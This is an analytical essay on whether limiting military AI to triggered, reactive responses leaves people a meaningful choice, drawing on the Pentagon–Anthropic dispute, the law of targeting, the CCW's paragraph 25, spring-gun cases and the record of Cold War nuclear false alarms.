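# Whether limiting military AI to triggered, reactive responses leaves people a meaningful choice

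## The claim that a purely reactive machine leaves the choice to people

A reactive weapon fires when its sensors report an attack, without a further order. Such weapons are common. Warships carry radar-guided guns that automatically fire on incoming missiles, and some tanks carry launchers that shoot down rockets a few metres from the hull. The Soviet Union applied the idea to nuclear war with Perimeter, a system meant to ensure missiles could be launched after a strike had killed the country's leaders. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon's policy on AI weapons under President Biden, said in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s.

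Some officials, engineers and strategists say people still choose what a purely reactive weapon does. They argue that people wrote the rule and armed the system, and the attacker set it off, so the machine carries out a choice without making one. Others take the opposite view. An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. When an interviewer for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a podcast, put this definition to the military analyst Paul Scharre, he described such a weapon as "making its own decisions on the battlefield about who to kill". A gun that shoots only at missiles also fits the definition but may kill nobody, which is one reason the two sides misunderstand each other.

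### The Pentagon, Anthropic and the 90-second missile

The argument became a public quarrel in the winter of 2025–26. The previous autumn, the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, had told Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, to lift its restrictions on military use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Emil Michael, the undersecretary who ran the talks for the Pentagon, used hypothetical scenarios to challenge the weapons restriction.

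In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Michael defended automatic responses with two examples. The first was Golden Dome, a planned missile shield with some of its weapons in orbit. If the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, he argued, a human operator "may not be able to discriminate with their own eyes" what to shoot at. He said an automatic response would carry little risk because it would happen in space and "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". His second example was a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers, which he suggested no one could object to.

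The two sides disagree about what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) first reported the story. People familiar with the administration said that Amodei had told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic's spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every version of the contract language the company had proposed would have let its models support missile defence. Michael stuck to his account, telling Pirate Wires (2026) that Anthropic had half-granted an exception and then added "just call me every time something happens", and that 20 people in the room could confirm it. He dated the meeting to 4 December 2025 in a sworn declaration.

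Accounts of the exchange differ. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* reports a defence official's version, which involves an intercontinental ballistic missile and a meeting in January. By August 2026, the 90 seconds in Michael's account had become two minutes, according to a podcast transcript reprinted by the naval blogger CDR Salamander in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on the military's chain of decision beyond its usage policies, and struck down the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under another law, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s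 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The two sides still give conflicting accounts of what Amodei said at the meeting.

Anthropic and the Pentagon differed little on missile defence. Michael himself said that Anthropic was willing to make exceptions for the drones and the missile, and on 24 February 2026 Amodei again told the Pentagon that it could use Claude to automate missile defence. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely and leave the machine to choose and attack targets. He did not object to them on principle and accepted that they might prove critical to national defence, but he thought today's AI systems were not reliable enough to run them.

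Michael rejected the method of making exceptions. He said he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. This is in tension with the defence of reactive machines, because a trigger (the condition, read by sensors, that sets off a response without a further order) is also a list of cases that somebody drew up beforehand. Michael could fairly reply that a contract has to cover whatever a department of three million people may do, while the trigger of a laser over a base has to cover one patch of sky for one night. But that reply weakens as the trigger becomes broader.

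### The argument in full

The people who write the rule choose the trigger, the weapon, and the target profile, which is the set of sensor readings that the system treats as a target. The people who arm the system choose where and when it operates, and can leave it switched off. After that, only the attacker controls whether the system responds, and can avoid the response by not attacking. The machine has nothing left to decide, because the same readings always produce the same response, whereas a frightened young soldier ordered to return fire might not act the same way twice. Armies already treat a standing order as the decision of the officer who gave it, even if that officer is asleep when a sentry acts on it. On this view, a trigger is a standing order that the machine carries out without the discretion a sentry would have.

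The argument is stronger when time is short. If an operator can't tell a warhead from a decoy in 90 seconds, then requiring the operator to approve each shot delays the response without adding any judgement, and the delay endangers the people in the missile's path.

Michael's other public remarks fit this reading. In October 2026 he told The Information that "you can't give models the control over humans" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). An official can believe that and still want lasers that fire by themselves, if he thinks of the laser as obeying people rather than controlling them.

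Two of the premises can fail, though. "The attacker set it off" is true only when there is an attacker. The trigger responds to readings, and in a false alarm those readings indicate an attack that is not taking place. The only people who chose anything are then those who wrote the rule and armed the system, and they meant it to respond to a real attack.

The claim that people wrote the rule is less accurate when software learns its target profile from data. Michael told Pirate Wires that Golden Dome might use AI to tell a decoy from a missile and to pick a weapon to suit the trajectory. Engineers of such a system choose examples, test the result and accept some rate of error, but nobody writes down the rule that separates a decoy from a warhead. The engineers do decide to trust the software, but that is some way removed from deciding about an object in the sky. A promise that the same input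 always gives the same output is also little reassurance if nobody can say beforehand which inputs the software will get wrong.

### Interception, return fire and retaliation

"Responding to an attack" covers three quite different acts, and the claim does not fare equally well in all of them.

An interception system strikes the incoming weapon that triggered it. If a drone flies at a base, for example, a laser burns the drone. The system therefore doesn't need to determine who sent the weapon or from where. It can still hit the wrong target if its sensors misidentify an object. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down allied aircraft that they had classed as missiles. Michael's point about space is a good one here, because fewer friendly aircraft and airliners can stray into the line of fire there.

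Return fire strikes the place or machine the attack seems to come from. A radar tracks a mortar shell, a computer calculates the launch point from its arc, and a howitzer shells that point. The mortar shell triggers the response, but the target is a patch of ground that the computer inferred. The mortar crew may have driven off by then. It may also have set up next to a school, perhaps on purpose, since an enemy who knows that the howitzer will fire at the launch point can choose where its shells land.

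Retaliation strikes other targets belonging to the attacker, usually from a list drawn up earlier. For example, if satellites detect missiles rising from an enemy's silos, the country under attack might launch its own at airfields, command bunkers and ports. Those places may have played no part in the event that triggered the launch.

Only in interception, then, is the target also the trigger. Retaliation best supports the claim that people choose the target, because planners chose every place on the list by name, whereas the laser's makers chose only a class of objects. But retaliation gives the least support to the claim that people choose whether to strike at all. A defender who is sure that an object is a warhead has few reasons to let it through, while a government has many reasons to hold back a nuclear strike, including doubt about the warning, hope of ending the war, and concern for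 the people who live near the airfields. A government that makes the strike automatic settles all of these in advance. The claim sounds most natural in Michael's examples because they leave the least to decide, so its plausibility there does not carry over to the other two cases.

The terms the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic did not distinguish between interception, return fire and retaliation, which differ in how far the thing struck lies from the thing detected. *Anthropic*, an account of emails released in court (Constantin, 2026), reports that the Pentagon asked for the models to cover "all lawful uses", a phrase that separates uses only by whether the law allows them. But the Pentagon does draw a line at the retaliation end of that range. A senior defence official told the Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that a human remains in the loop "on all decisions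 on whether to employ nuclear weapons".

### Where a person can still refuse

A person can decide at five moments: when writing the rule, when arming the system, when confirming an alarm, when vetoing a pending response, and when recalling or destroying a weapon already launched. A system may allow all five or only the first two.

An opportunity to decide is a meaningful choice only if four conditions hold: the person knows about the particular case, not just cases of its kind; they have time to think; they may refuse without disobeying an order; and their refusal takes effect, so that the weapon stays put or comes down.

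| Point of decision | Knows about this case? | Has time? | May refuse? | Does refusal take effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | No | Months or years | Usually | Yes, for all later cases at once |
| Arming the system | Knows the setting, not the attack | Often hours or days | Depends on orders | Yes, while the system stays off |
| Confirming an alarm | Yes, as far as the sensors show it | Seconds or minutes | Depends on orders | Yes, if the system waits for an answer |
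| Vetoing a response | Yes, as far as the sensors show it | Seconds or minutes | Depends on orders | Only if it comes before the shot |
| Recalling or destroying the weapon | Yes, perhaps with newer information | The time of flight | Depends on orders | Only if the weapon can receive the signal |

This pattern weakens the claim, because people have plenty of time only before anyone knows about the specific case. In the 90-second example, the person who wrote the rule had months but had never heard of this missile. The officer on duty can see it on a screen but has little time to act. The phone call in Michael's version of the story would have been worse than either, since it would have left the refusal to a company executive who couldn't see the screen and had even fewer seconds left.

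So nobody makes a meaningful choice about whether to intercept that particular missile. Losing that choice may be acceptable if the trigger is narrow and nothing else is in the sky. But this would only justify giving up the choice. It doesn't support the claim that people still have it.

The four conditions condense a debate about "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons and the protection of civilians, introduced the phrase to the debate over autonomous weapons in 2013 and called for such control over each attack. It wanted the operator to have adequate information about the target and the surroundings, to start the attack by a positive act, and to be accountable for the outcome. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes developed the idea in a 2016 briefing paper for diplomats, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. They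 asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability. The conditions about knowledge and time are taken almost directly from these lists, and the two about refusal specify what a chance to intervene must include. The test leaves out accountability because it comes after the attack, and a commander can be held accountable even for a strike that nobody had a chance to stop.

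The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven are more favourable to the reactive machine. Their 2018 paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, sets two conditions for such control. Under the first, tracking, the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the second, tracing, it must be possible to follow an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understood what the system could do and their own responsibility for it. Neither condition requires an operator to approve each shot. A well-built interceptor that holds fire when an airliner crosses its path could meet both with no operator present. A system could also fail them despite having an operator, if that operator is bored and approves everything.

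This is probably the best philosophical basis available for the claim, but a trigger tracks people's reasons only as far as its sensors can detect the facts those reasons depend on. A radar can measure speed and heading, but it can't detect that the enemy's president has just telephoned to say the launch was an accident.

Military writers usually classify systems by a person's role in the "loop" of detecting, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the machine fires only after a person confirms. With a human on the loop, the machine fires by itself while a person watches and can veto it. With a human out of the loop, no one can step in, so people control only the rule for firing and whether to arm the machine.

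The labels describe who could act, but not whether that person has the time or knowledge to do it. ARI's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argued that on-the-loop supervision decays into rubber-stamping in real operations because of shrinking decision times and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The labels also don't always fit. Semafor's *Autonomous weapons need more guardrails as AI takes hold* gives the example of a drone that a pilot flies by remote control, then switches to autonomous mode to get past jamming once a target has been identified. The pilot was in the loop for the choice of target but may be out of it for the strike.

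Horowitz and Kahn, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Officials may soon have to put some of this into writing, because a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomy in weapons within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

The degree of human control matters even for nuclear weapons, where the policy sounds absolute. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, told the Washington Post that having a human in the loop was not enough, and that the question was how far AI would shape the human's decision. A president who approves a launch because a computer reports incoming missiles has satisfied the Pentagon's policy. Whether that president had a meaningful choice depends on how many minutes were left and whether there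 was any evidence besides the computer's report.

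## Whether a rule set in advance selects the target

At a United Nations meeting in Geneva in April 2018, British diplomats argued that Phalanx, the radar-guided gun that defends warships against missiles, can detect a target from parameters its controller has specified, but cannot both detect and select one by its own reasoning. On this account, a person selects the target by entering the parameters, and the gun then only finds whatever fits them.

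Whether that is right depends on what selecting a target means. Most definitions of an autonomous weapon rely on the phrase, but Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, found no authoritative account of what it involves. Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, developed an account from the procedures NATO's armed forces follow when people choose targets.

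### Selection as a process of narrowing

Selecting a target means preferring some candidates to others by some criterion, and NATO does this in stages. Its political body, the North Atlantic Council, approves the kinds of target that commanders may consider. Intelligence staff look for particular candidates and build a file on each, and the intelligence is checked for quality. At validation, reviewers assess whether the candidate is a lawful target and place it on a list of approved, restricted or forbidden targets. The commander ranks the approved targets and orders the strikes. Just before firing, the crew must confirm that the object in front of them is the one on the list. When a target turns up unexpectedly, officers apply the same checks quickly, often within a single cell.

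Selection is spread across several steps in this sequence. Sari concludes that even a genuinely autonomous weapon doesn't do all the selecting, because people have already chosen the category, built the target profile and fixed how close a match must be. This partly supports defenders of reactive weapons, since whoever wrote the trigger did select, in the sense of ruling out nearly everything. But their filters may leave one candidate or several hundred, and the weapon narrows down whatever remains.

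When a cruise missile flies to fixed coordinates, people have already chosen the specific target. The same is true of a missile fired at a radar the operator has picked, since the missile's sensor only improves its aim. A weapon could in theory run the whole cycle itself, from finding candidates to judging whether they are lawful targets, but Sari thinks this is unrealistic for now because the weapon would need something close to a headquarters' computing power and intelligence feeds on board. The weapons that matter for the argument fall between these cases: people choose a category of target, and the weapon searches for members of it, as automatic defences such as Phalanx do.

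Sari groups mines and booby-traps with the cruise missile as devices that do no selecting, because they typically compare nothing and only react to a stimulus. This gives little support to a defender of reactive weapons who might argue that an automatic gun only reacts too. Phalanx searches, evaluates threats and passes over most of what its radar detects, which a tripwire can't do. Even if a tripwire selects nobody, it doesn't follow that a person made the selection. If someone steps on a mine a month after a soldier buried it, neither the soldier nor anyone else has picked out that person.

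### What the Harpy does after launch

In the law of war, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, covers this last stage. It requires the people planning or ordering an attack to take every feasible step to check that the target is a lawful military one. Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information about the prospective target, assessing how reliable that information is, determining the target's legal status, and confirming that the specific object about to be hit is the one already assessed.

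*Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026) rests most of its argument on confirming the individual object, which it calls individuation. The duty covers the specific thing that will be hit. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't establish whether the shape on the sensor is a launcher or, in the example it uses, an ice-cream van. Courts and military manuals mostly support this view. Norway's manual requires attackers to locate the right person when they plan an attack on a person. When Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, appealed against his conviction, the Yugoslavia tribunal refused to judge the lawfulness of attacks by the character of the zones they fell in and looked instead at whom each incident had targeted.

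The operators of the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that destroys air-defence radars, can launch it towards an area without knowing where the radars are and leave it to find them. It circles there, detects radar emissions and compares each one with a stored library of hostile signatures. When it finds a match, it dives at the radar. If the radar stops emitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

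People finish the legal characterisation before launch. They decide that active hostile radars are military objectives, assemble the signature library and set the confidence a match must reach. The Harpy then does at least part of the other three tasks, which are gathering the emissions, assessing the match and selecting one emitter. No operator could have confirmed that emitter beforehand, because no particular emitter had been selected when the weapon was launched.

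The Harpy is an easy case in one respect, because it detects the feature that makes its target lawful, the hostile emission, and strikes at once. Sari contrasts it with the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that recognises targets by camera. In its standard use, the pilot still assigns a target to each bomb. Sari asks what would happen if operators sent such a weapon to search an area for targets whose positions nobody knew, such as mobile air defences and artillery. It would have to rely on learned visual features as proxies for the legally relevant ones, rank the candidates it found, and track one until it struck. If the software also adjusted its own profiles or thresholds, it would no longer be clear whether it was applying the operator's characterisation or making a new one. The same doubt would apply to a missile shield that had learned from data how to tell warheads from decoys.

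The Harpy also exposes a weakness in the claim itself, because it is reactive but not defensive. People wrote its rule and armed it, and the radar's crew triggered it and could have avoided the strike by leaving the radar off. The Harpy therefore fits every part of the argument for reactive machines. Yet switching on a radar is not an attack, and the people who launched the Harpy can't say which radar it will destroy. The crew's action caused the strike, but that doesn't establish who chose the target.

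Weighing a strike's expected harm to civilians against its military value raises the same difficulty, because nobody can estimate the harm without knowing where the target is and what is around it. Sari sees three options. The weapon can return the decision to a person, along with its sensor data, which takes time. It can do the weighing itself, which lawyers widely agree is beyond current systems. Or its makers can program it to break off whenever the attack might harm civilians or their property. Breaking off would suit a triggered response that has only seconds to work, but the commander of a base on the edge of a town may not want a laser that holds fire whenever a drone passes in front of a house.

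### Paragraph 25 and the chair's understandings

Governments have recently taken a position on whether a preset rule makes a weapon any less autonomous, through a group of experts from the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. In a briefing published by the Government of the Netherlands as *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, listed the treatment of existing defensive systems among the controversial points. Some delegations wanted a broad definition that left no loopholes, while others feared it would cover weapons they already used lawfully.

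Much of the dispute was over which verbs should describe the system. A draft of May 2025 described a system that can "select and engage" a target. The December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), restored "identify" before those verbs and added that a system can still fit the description when a person has defined the parameters of its targets. In June 2026 the chair balanced that with an exclusion for systems used in attacks where the people planning or carrying them out determine the specific target or group of targets.

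These provisions became paragraph 25 of the group's final report. The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week. Hours before the adoption, the chair read the understandings behind paragraph 25 into the record, according to a United Nations transcript. He said the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them. The test is therefore what a system can do, not the purpose it was designed for. The group had considered proposals based on purpose or primary function but had not adopted them.

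He also explained that a specific group of targets is one that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If people set only a category and the system determines which objects within it to engage, the system still counts as autonomous.

A rule such as "shoot at anything that flies towards this ship above a certain speed" defines a class of targets, so on the chair's reading an automatic naval gun operating under that rule is an autonomous weapon, even if its purpose is defensive. The word "lethal" in the group's title doesn't clearly exempt a gun that shoots only at missiles. The group dropped a draft definition of lethality as the capacity to kill a person, and the chair said that the description includes any system with the stated capability.

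Paragraph 25 is good evidence of how governments now use the word "autonomous", but weaker evidence about who decides. It is a working characterisation in a report written for a review conference in November 2026, and calling a weapon autonomous doesn't forbid it. The United Kingdom welcomed the report but may not have changed its mind about Phalanx.

At the same meeting, Turkey put on record that it understood paragraph 25 as merely descriptive. It also said that paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions that stay within mission parameters a human has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". Turkey held that this earlier authorisation is enough, and that human control need not be constant or direct. This version of the claim is more defensible than saying that a weapon defending itself selects nothing, because it accepts that the machine does some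 of the choosing and argues only that people permitted it.

The American definition is close to the group's but differs in one word, "intended". The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines autonomous weapons in the usual way, by their ability to select and engage targets unaided once activated. It calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Neither definition treats writing a general rule as selecting the individual target, though the directive exempts some defensive systems from a senior review. But "intended" makes the designer's purpose relevant, which it is not under the chair's reading. A missile meant for one ship but able to lock on to its neighbour might be semi-autonomous under the directive but open to dispute under the group's definition. S.4697, a Senate bill in the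 U.S. Congress, keeps the word "intended".

Vague definitions also make counts hard to reconcile. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes lethal autonomous weapons as not yet in widespread development. That is consistent with Horowitz's count of about 40 militaries only if most of the automatic defences he has in mind fall outside the primer's category. Yet they seem to fit the primer's description of a system that identifies and destroys a target without manual control.

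### Whether the decision can be complete at activation

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of war, agrees that an autonomous weapon selects its own targets. According to Sari, the ICRC argued in a December 2025 position paper that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful. Since nobody intervenes after activation, people must make every such judgement by then. The ICRC therefore treats activation as the start of the attack. Whoever activates the weapon must be satisfied that every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, will be lawful.

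The ICRC wants strict limits on targets, area and duration so that a person could realistically meet this demanding condition. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asked the group to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Earlier drafts had contained this restriction, but the group had removed it. The ICRC argued that other targets can change status while the weapon is active. For example, a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying only civilians by the time of the strike. The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by a person's presence.

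On this reading, the ICRC's position implies that arming a system can complete the human decision if the rule is so narrow, and the setting so well known, that nothing likely to happen afterwards would change a reasonable person's mind.

Sari objects that the ICRC can't separate the technical tasks it allows machines to perform from the legal judgements it reserves for people. When the Harpy matches an emission to its library, it is gathering information and assessing its reliability, and Article 57 makes both part of the legal duty. He also objects that nobody can complete verification at activation, because there is no individual object to verify then. Finally, he argues that the ICRC contradicts itself. According to the Lieber Institute version, the ICRC endorses the view that attackers may not classify objects as targets in advance, because doing so would cancel the duty to keep checking.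 It also wants attackers to keep collecting information during an attack where feasible. But if the attack begins when a weapon that picks its own targets is activated, only the machine is there to do that checking.

Sari argues that the ICRC's premises, taken strictly, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, because people would have to make a judgement before activating the weapon that is possible only afterwards. A few scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC doesn't.

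The objection about the missing object is probably less decisive than Sari makes it out to be. People can have good grounds for a belief about an object they have never seen if they know enough about where it will appear. A wartime captain who knows that no friendly or civilian aircraft is within 300 kilometres has good reason to think that anything diving at her ship at twice the speed of sound is a missile. That belief covers a missile that arrives while she is asleep. Her grounds weaken as the hours pass and as more kinds of object come within range. The ICRC's anticipatory judgement therefore seems possible for a short time over an empty ocean, but it isn't possible near a busy airport, where Sari's objection fully applies.

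Both sides accept that no person confirms the individual object after activation, and Sari is willing to let the machine confirm it. On his reading, the duty to do everything feasible requires human involvement where people can verify better and have time to do so. Where waiting for a person would destroy the military advantage, the law may allow all four tasks to pass to a machine that verifies well enough. This is a serious argument that automatic interception can be lawful, but it treats human judgement about the particular missile as dispensable and doesn't show that the rule contains that judgement.

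### Spring guns and punishment machines

Philosophers and judges faced a simpler form of this problem before anyone worried about AI weapons. They asked whether a person who sets a device that later strikes a wrongdoer, with nobody watching, made the whole decision by setting it.

The philosopher Warren Quinn came close to saying that a rule set in advance does select the target. In "The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish" (1985), he tried to explain why a society may punish someone for a crime that punishment can't undo. He argued that people may protect themselves by threatening in advance to punish attacks, and that their right to punish follows from their right to make that threat. He imagined mechanical devices that detect a wrong, find the person responsible, establish guilt and impose the penalty. He argued that if people may set up such devices to protect themselves, an offender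 isn't wronged when the devices later operate, even though nobody makes a further decision at that moment.

Quinn's argument is the best philosophical support for treating the writing of the rule as the decisive act. But his devices establish guilt, which means they perform the individual confirmation that Sari identifies. They do so reliably because Quinn was writing about the justification of punishment and could assume they made no mistakes. His argument may show that a device that never errs about its target needs no second human decision, but that conclusion doesn't apply to a weapon whose sensors sometimes confuse an airliner with a missile.

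"The Doomsday Machine" (1980), by the legal philosopher Larry Alexander, describes a machine that automatically punishes wrongdoing with a penalty far out of proportion to the offence. Everyone has fair warning and can stay safe by obeying the law. If the offender's free choice to set the machine off were enough to justify what it does, no penalty would be too harsh, and a machine that killed shoplifters would be acceptable once the notices were up. Most people reject that, however well such a machine might deter crime. Similarly, an attacker who could have avoided a military response by not attacking has less ground for complaint, but that can't by itself settle how much force the response should use, or on whom.

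Two American courts ruled on real devices. In Katko v. Briney (1971), Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse in Iowa that intruders had broken into for years. They tied a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from its trigger to the bedroom door. Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and jars, opened the door and lost part of his leg. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld a jury's award of $30,000 against the couple. It reasoned that owners may not use a device to do what they could not lawfully do in person, which includes shooting someone for stealing from an empty house.

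Under that principle, a court judges a spring gun's shot by asking whether the owner could lawfully have fired it in person. A spring gun that happened to hit a murderous intruder might therefore be lawful, even though its owner had no idea who would open the door.

The California Supreme Court rejected this reasoning about criminal liability in People v. Ceballos (1974). Don Ceballos had mounted a pistol in his garage after a suspected break-in, and it shot a 16-year-old in the face. Neither the boy nor his companion was armed. Ceballos argued that he could lawfully have fired if he had been there. The court disagreed, since the burglary threatened nobody's life, but it also rejected the comparison between the device and a person on the spot. It reasoned that a child, a firefighter or a police officer might open the same door, and that mechanical devices are "without mercy or discretion",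 whereas a person who is present may realise that there is no need to shoot.

In both cases the courts readily attributed the shot to the person who set the trap, which supports one part of the claim, that people are answerable for what their devices do. But Ceballos was answerable partly because he had given up a judgement he ought to have kept. Responsibility for a shot doesn't show that anybody decided to fire it at the person it hit.

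Better sensors could supply some of the information the spring gun lacked. A camera might recognise a firefighter's uniform or detect that the intruder had turned to leave. Mercy is harder to write down in advance. The Brineys tried when, at Bertha's suggestion, they lowered the gun from stomach height so that it would hit the legs. That was lenient towards intruders in general, but only somebody looking at Katko with his jars could have decided to let him go.

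The most important difference here between an incoming missile and Katko is that the missile has no one inside and no one owes it mercy. The judgement missing from an automatic interceptor is mostly about recognising the target, and sensors may do that better than a tired sailor. The spring-gun cases are much more relevant to weapons that shoot at places where people may be.

### Applying the analysis to the three responses

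| Response | What people settle beforehand | What only the moment can show | Autonomous on the chair's reading of paragraph 25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interception | The class of object, the area and the period | Whether this object is an incoming weapon, and what else is in the line of fire | Yes |
| Return fire | Which attacks count, and where shells may land | Who or what is now at the launch point | Yes, unless officers have already identified the battery |
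| Retaliation | Each target by name | Whether the attack is real, and whether striking still serves any purpose | Probably not, if the list is fixed |

Return fire has a weaker check on its target than the Harpy does. The Harpy homes on a signal that its target is still sending, and breaks off when the signal stops. A mortar sends no signal between shots, so the computer cannot check whether the crew is still at the launch point. Unless a drone or an observer looks first, no person or machine has confirmed the individual target.

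The entry for retaliation looks perverse. If sensors alone could launch a missile at an airfield that planners had chosen by name, the system would seem to fall outside paragraph 25 because people determined the specific target, even though no one had decided to attack. The definition depends on who picked the target, so it doesn't address automating the decision to attack. The International Criminal Court distinguished choosing a target from deciding to attack it in its 2019 judgment on the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda, where it described directing an attack as selecting the target and deciding on the attack.

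A target selected in advance may no longer be a military objective by the time of the strike. Under Danish and Norwegian military manuals, putting a target on an approved list doesn't complete its verification, and attackers must keep reassessing it until they strike. The British manual gives the example of a headquarters that stops being a military objective when the formation using it moves elsewhere. Britain ratified the 1977 protocol on the understanding that its new rules cover only conventional weapons, so these manuals may not bind the planner of a nuclear strike, though that planner's target list can become outdated in the same way.

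## The record of false alarms in nuclear early warning

A government that made retaliation automatic would be relying on its early warning system, the satellites, radars and computers that report a missile attack while the missiles are in flight. The United States and the Soviet Union both built such systems during the Cold War, and both had false alarms. No published record describes either country connecting these sensors to an automatic launch order, so there is no direct evidence of how an automatic response would have performed. But the archives include what appeared on the screens, sometimes minute by minute, which makes it possible to work out what a rule such as "respond when the display shows an attack" would have done.

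The American records are much more complete. By 1979 the US system used satellites to detect the heat of rocket motors soon after launch, and radars to track the missiles later. The data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which analysed it and sent the results to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the military command centre in the Pentagon; and a reserve centre in Maryland. The satellites and the newest radars also sent data on submarine-launched missiles directly to all four posts, so officers outside Colorado could compare NORAD's results with the data from the sensors.

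### Three levels of conference

When readings looked odd, the four posts conferred by telephone. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the alarms of 1980, and *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater 1980) describes three levels of conference and gives the number of calls at each.

| Conference | Who took part, and why | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
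|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers, about harmless events or changes to the sensors | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, evaluative | Duty officers, about a detection that might threaten North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers as well, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order first steps to help forces survive | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | The president and all senior officials as well | 0 | 0 |

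No missile attack conference had taken place before 1979. The 147 evaluative conferences averaged about two a week, but probably few of them felt like the start of a war. The satellites had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, so they also picked up other sources of heat in the atmosphere and on the ground.

The number of false alarms depends on where one starts counting. In March 1978, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski told President Carter in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (1978) that there had been seven since 1960. Three months later, Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, described in *Daily Report Item* (1978) a seven-minute threat assessment conference caused by a computer mistake at a single radar. NORAD staff told Hart and Goldwater that faulty computers or communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year. But nobody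 had kept records of these incidents before June 1980, which limits any estimate of how often such errors happen.

Official counts of threat assessment conferences differ. The senators counted four, while *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, lists a fifth on 6 June 1980. The senators were probably right, because a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), places the alarm below the level of a threat assessment conference.

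### Five cases and a fixed rule

The table covers five well-known cases. The two June alarms are on separate rows because the second came after engineers knew about the fault.

| Alarm | What the screens showed | Cause | Time | Forces alerted | What exposed the error | Result of "respond when the display shows an attack" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, October 1960 | A missile attack, from one radar in Greenland | Echoes from the moon | Unclear, but short | Unclear | Officers' doubts, by popular accounts | Response |
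| 9 November 1979 | About 1,400 missiles | Test software on live displays | Doubts within 1 minute, rejection within 6 to 8 | Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Response |
| 3 June 1980 | 2, then 200, then about 2,000 missiles at SAC, with other numbers at the Pentagon | A failed chip | 33 minutes in all | Bomber and tanker crews started engines, and a command plane took off in the Pacific | Silent sensors and numbers that made no sense | Response if tied to SAC's display, none if tied to NORAD's |
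| 6 June 1980 | About 2,000 missiles at SAC, with other numbers elsewhere | The same chip | NORAD's "no" in under 4 minutes, false numbers for 14 | Crews started engines again | The same evidence | The same as on 3 June |
| 26 September 1983 | One launch, rising to five | Probably sunlight on high clouds | Minutes | None known | Stanislav Petrov's judgement, then silent radars | Response |
| 25 January 1995 | One rocket rising off Norway | A research launch | Minutes | Russia's mobile nuclear command system | The rocket's path | Response, unless the rule required more than one missile |

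Setting a minimum number of missiles wouldn't have fixed the rule. A threshold of 100 would have filtered out the false alarms caused by the clouds and the Norwegian rocket, but not those caused by the chip or the test software, which showed much larger attacks. It would also have filtered out a real attack on the country's leaders by a single submarine.

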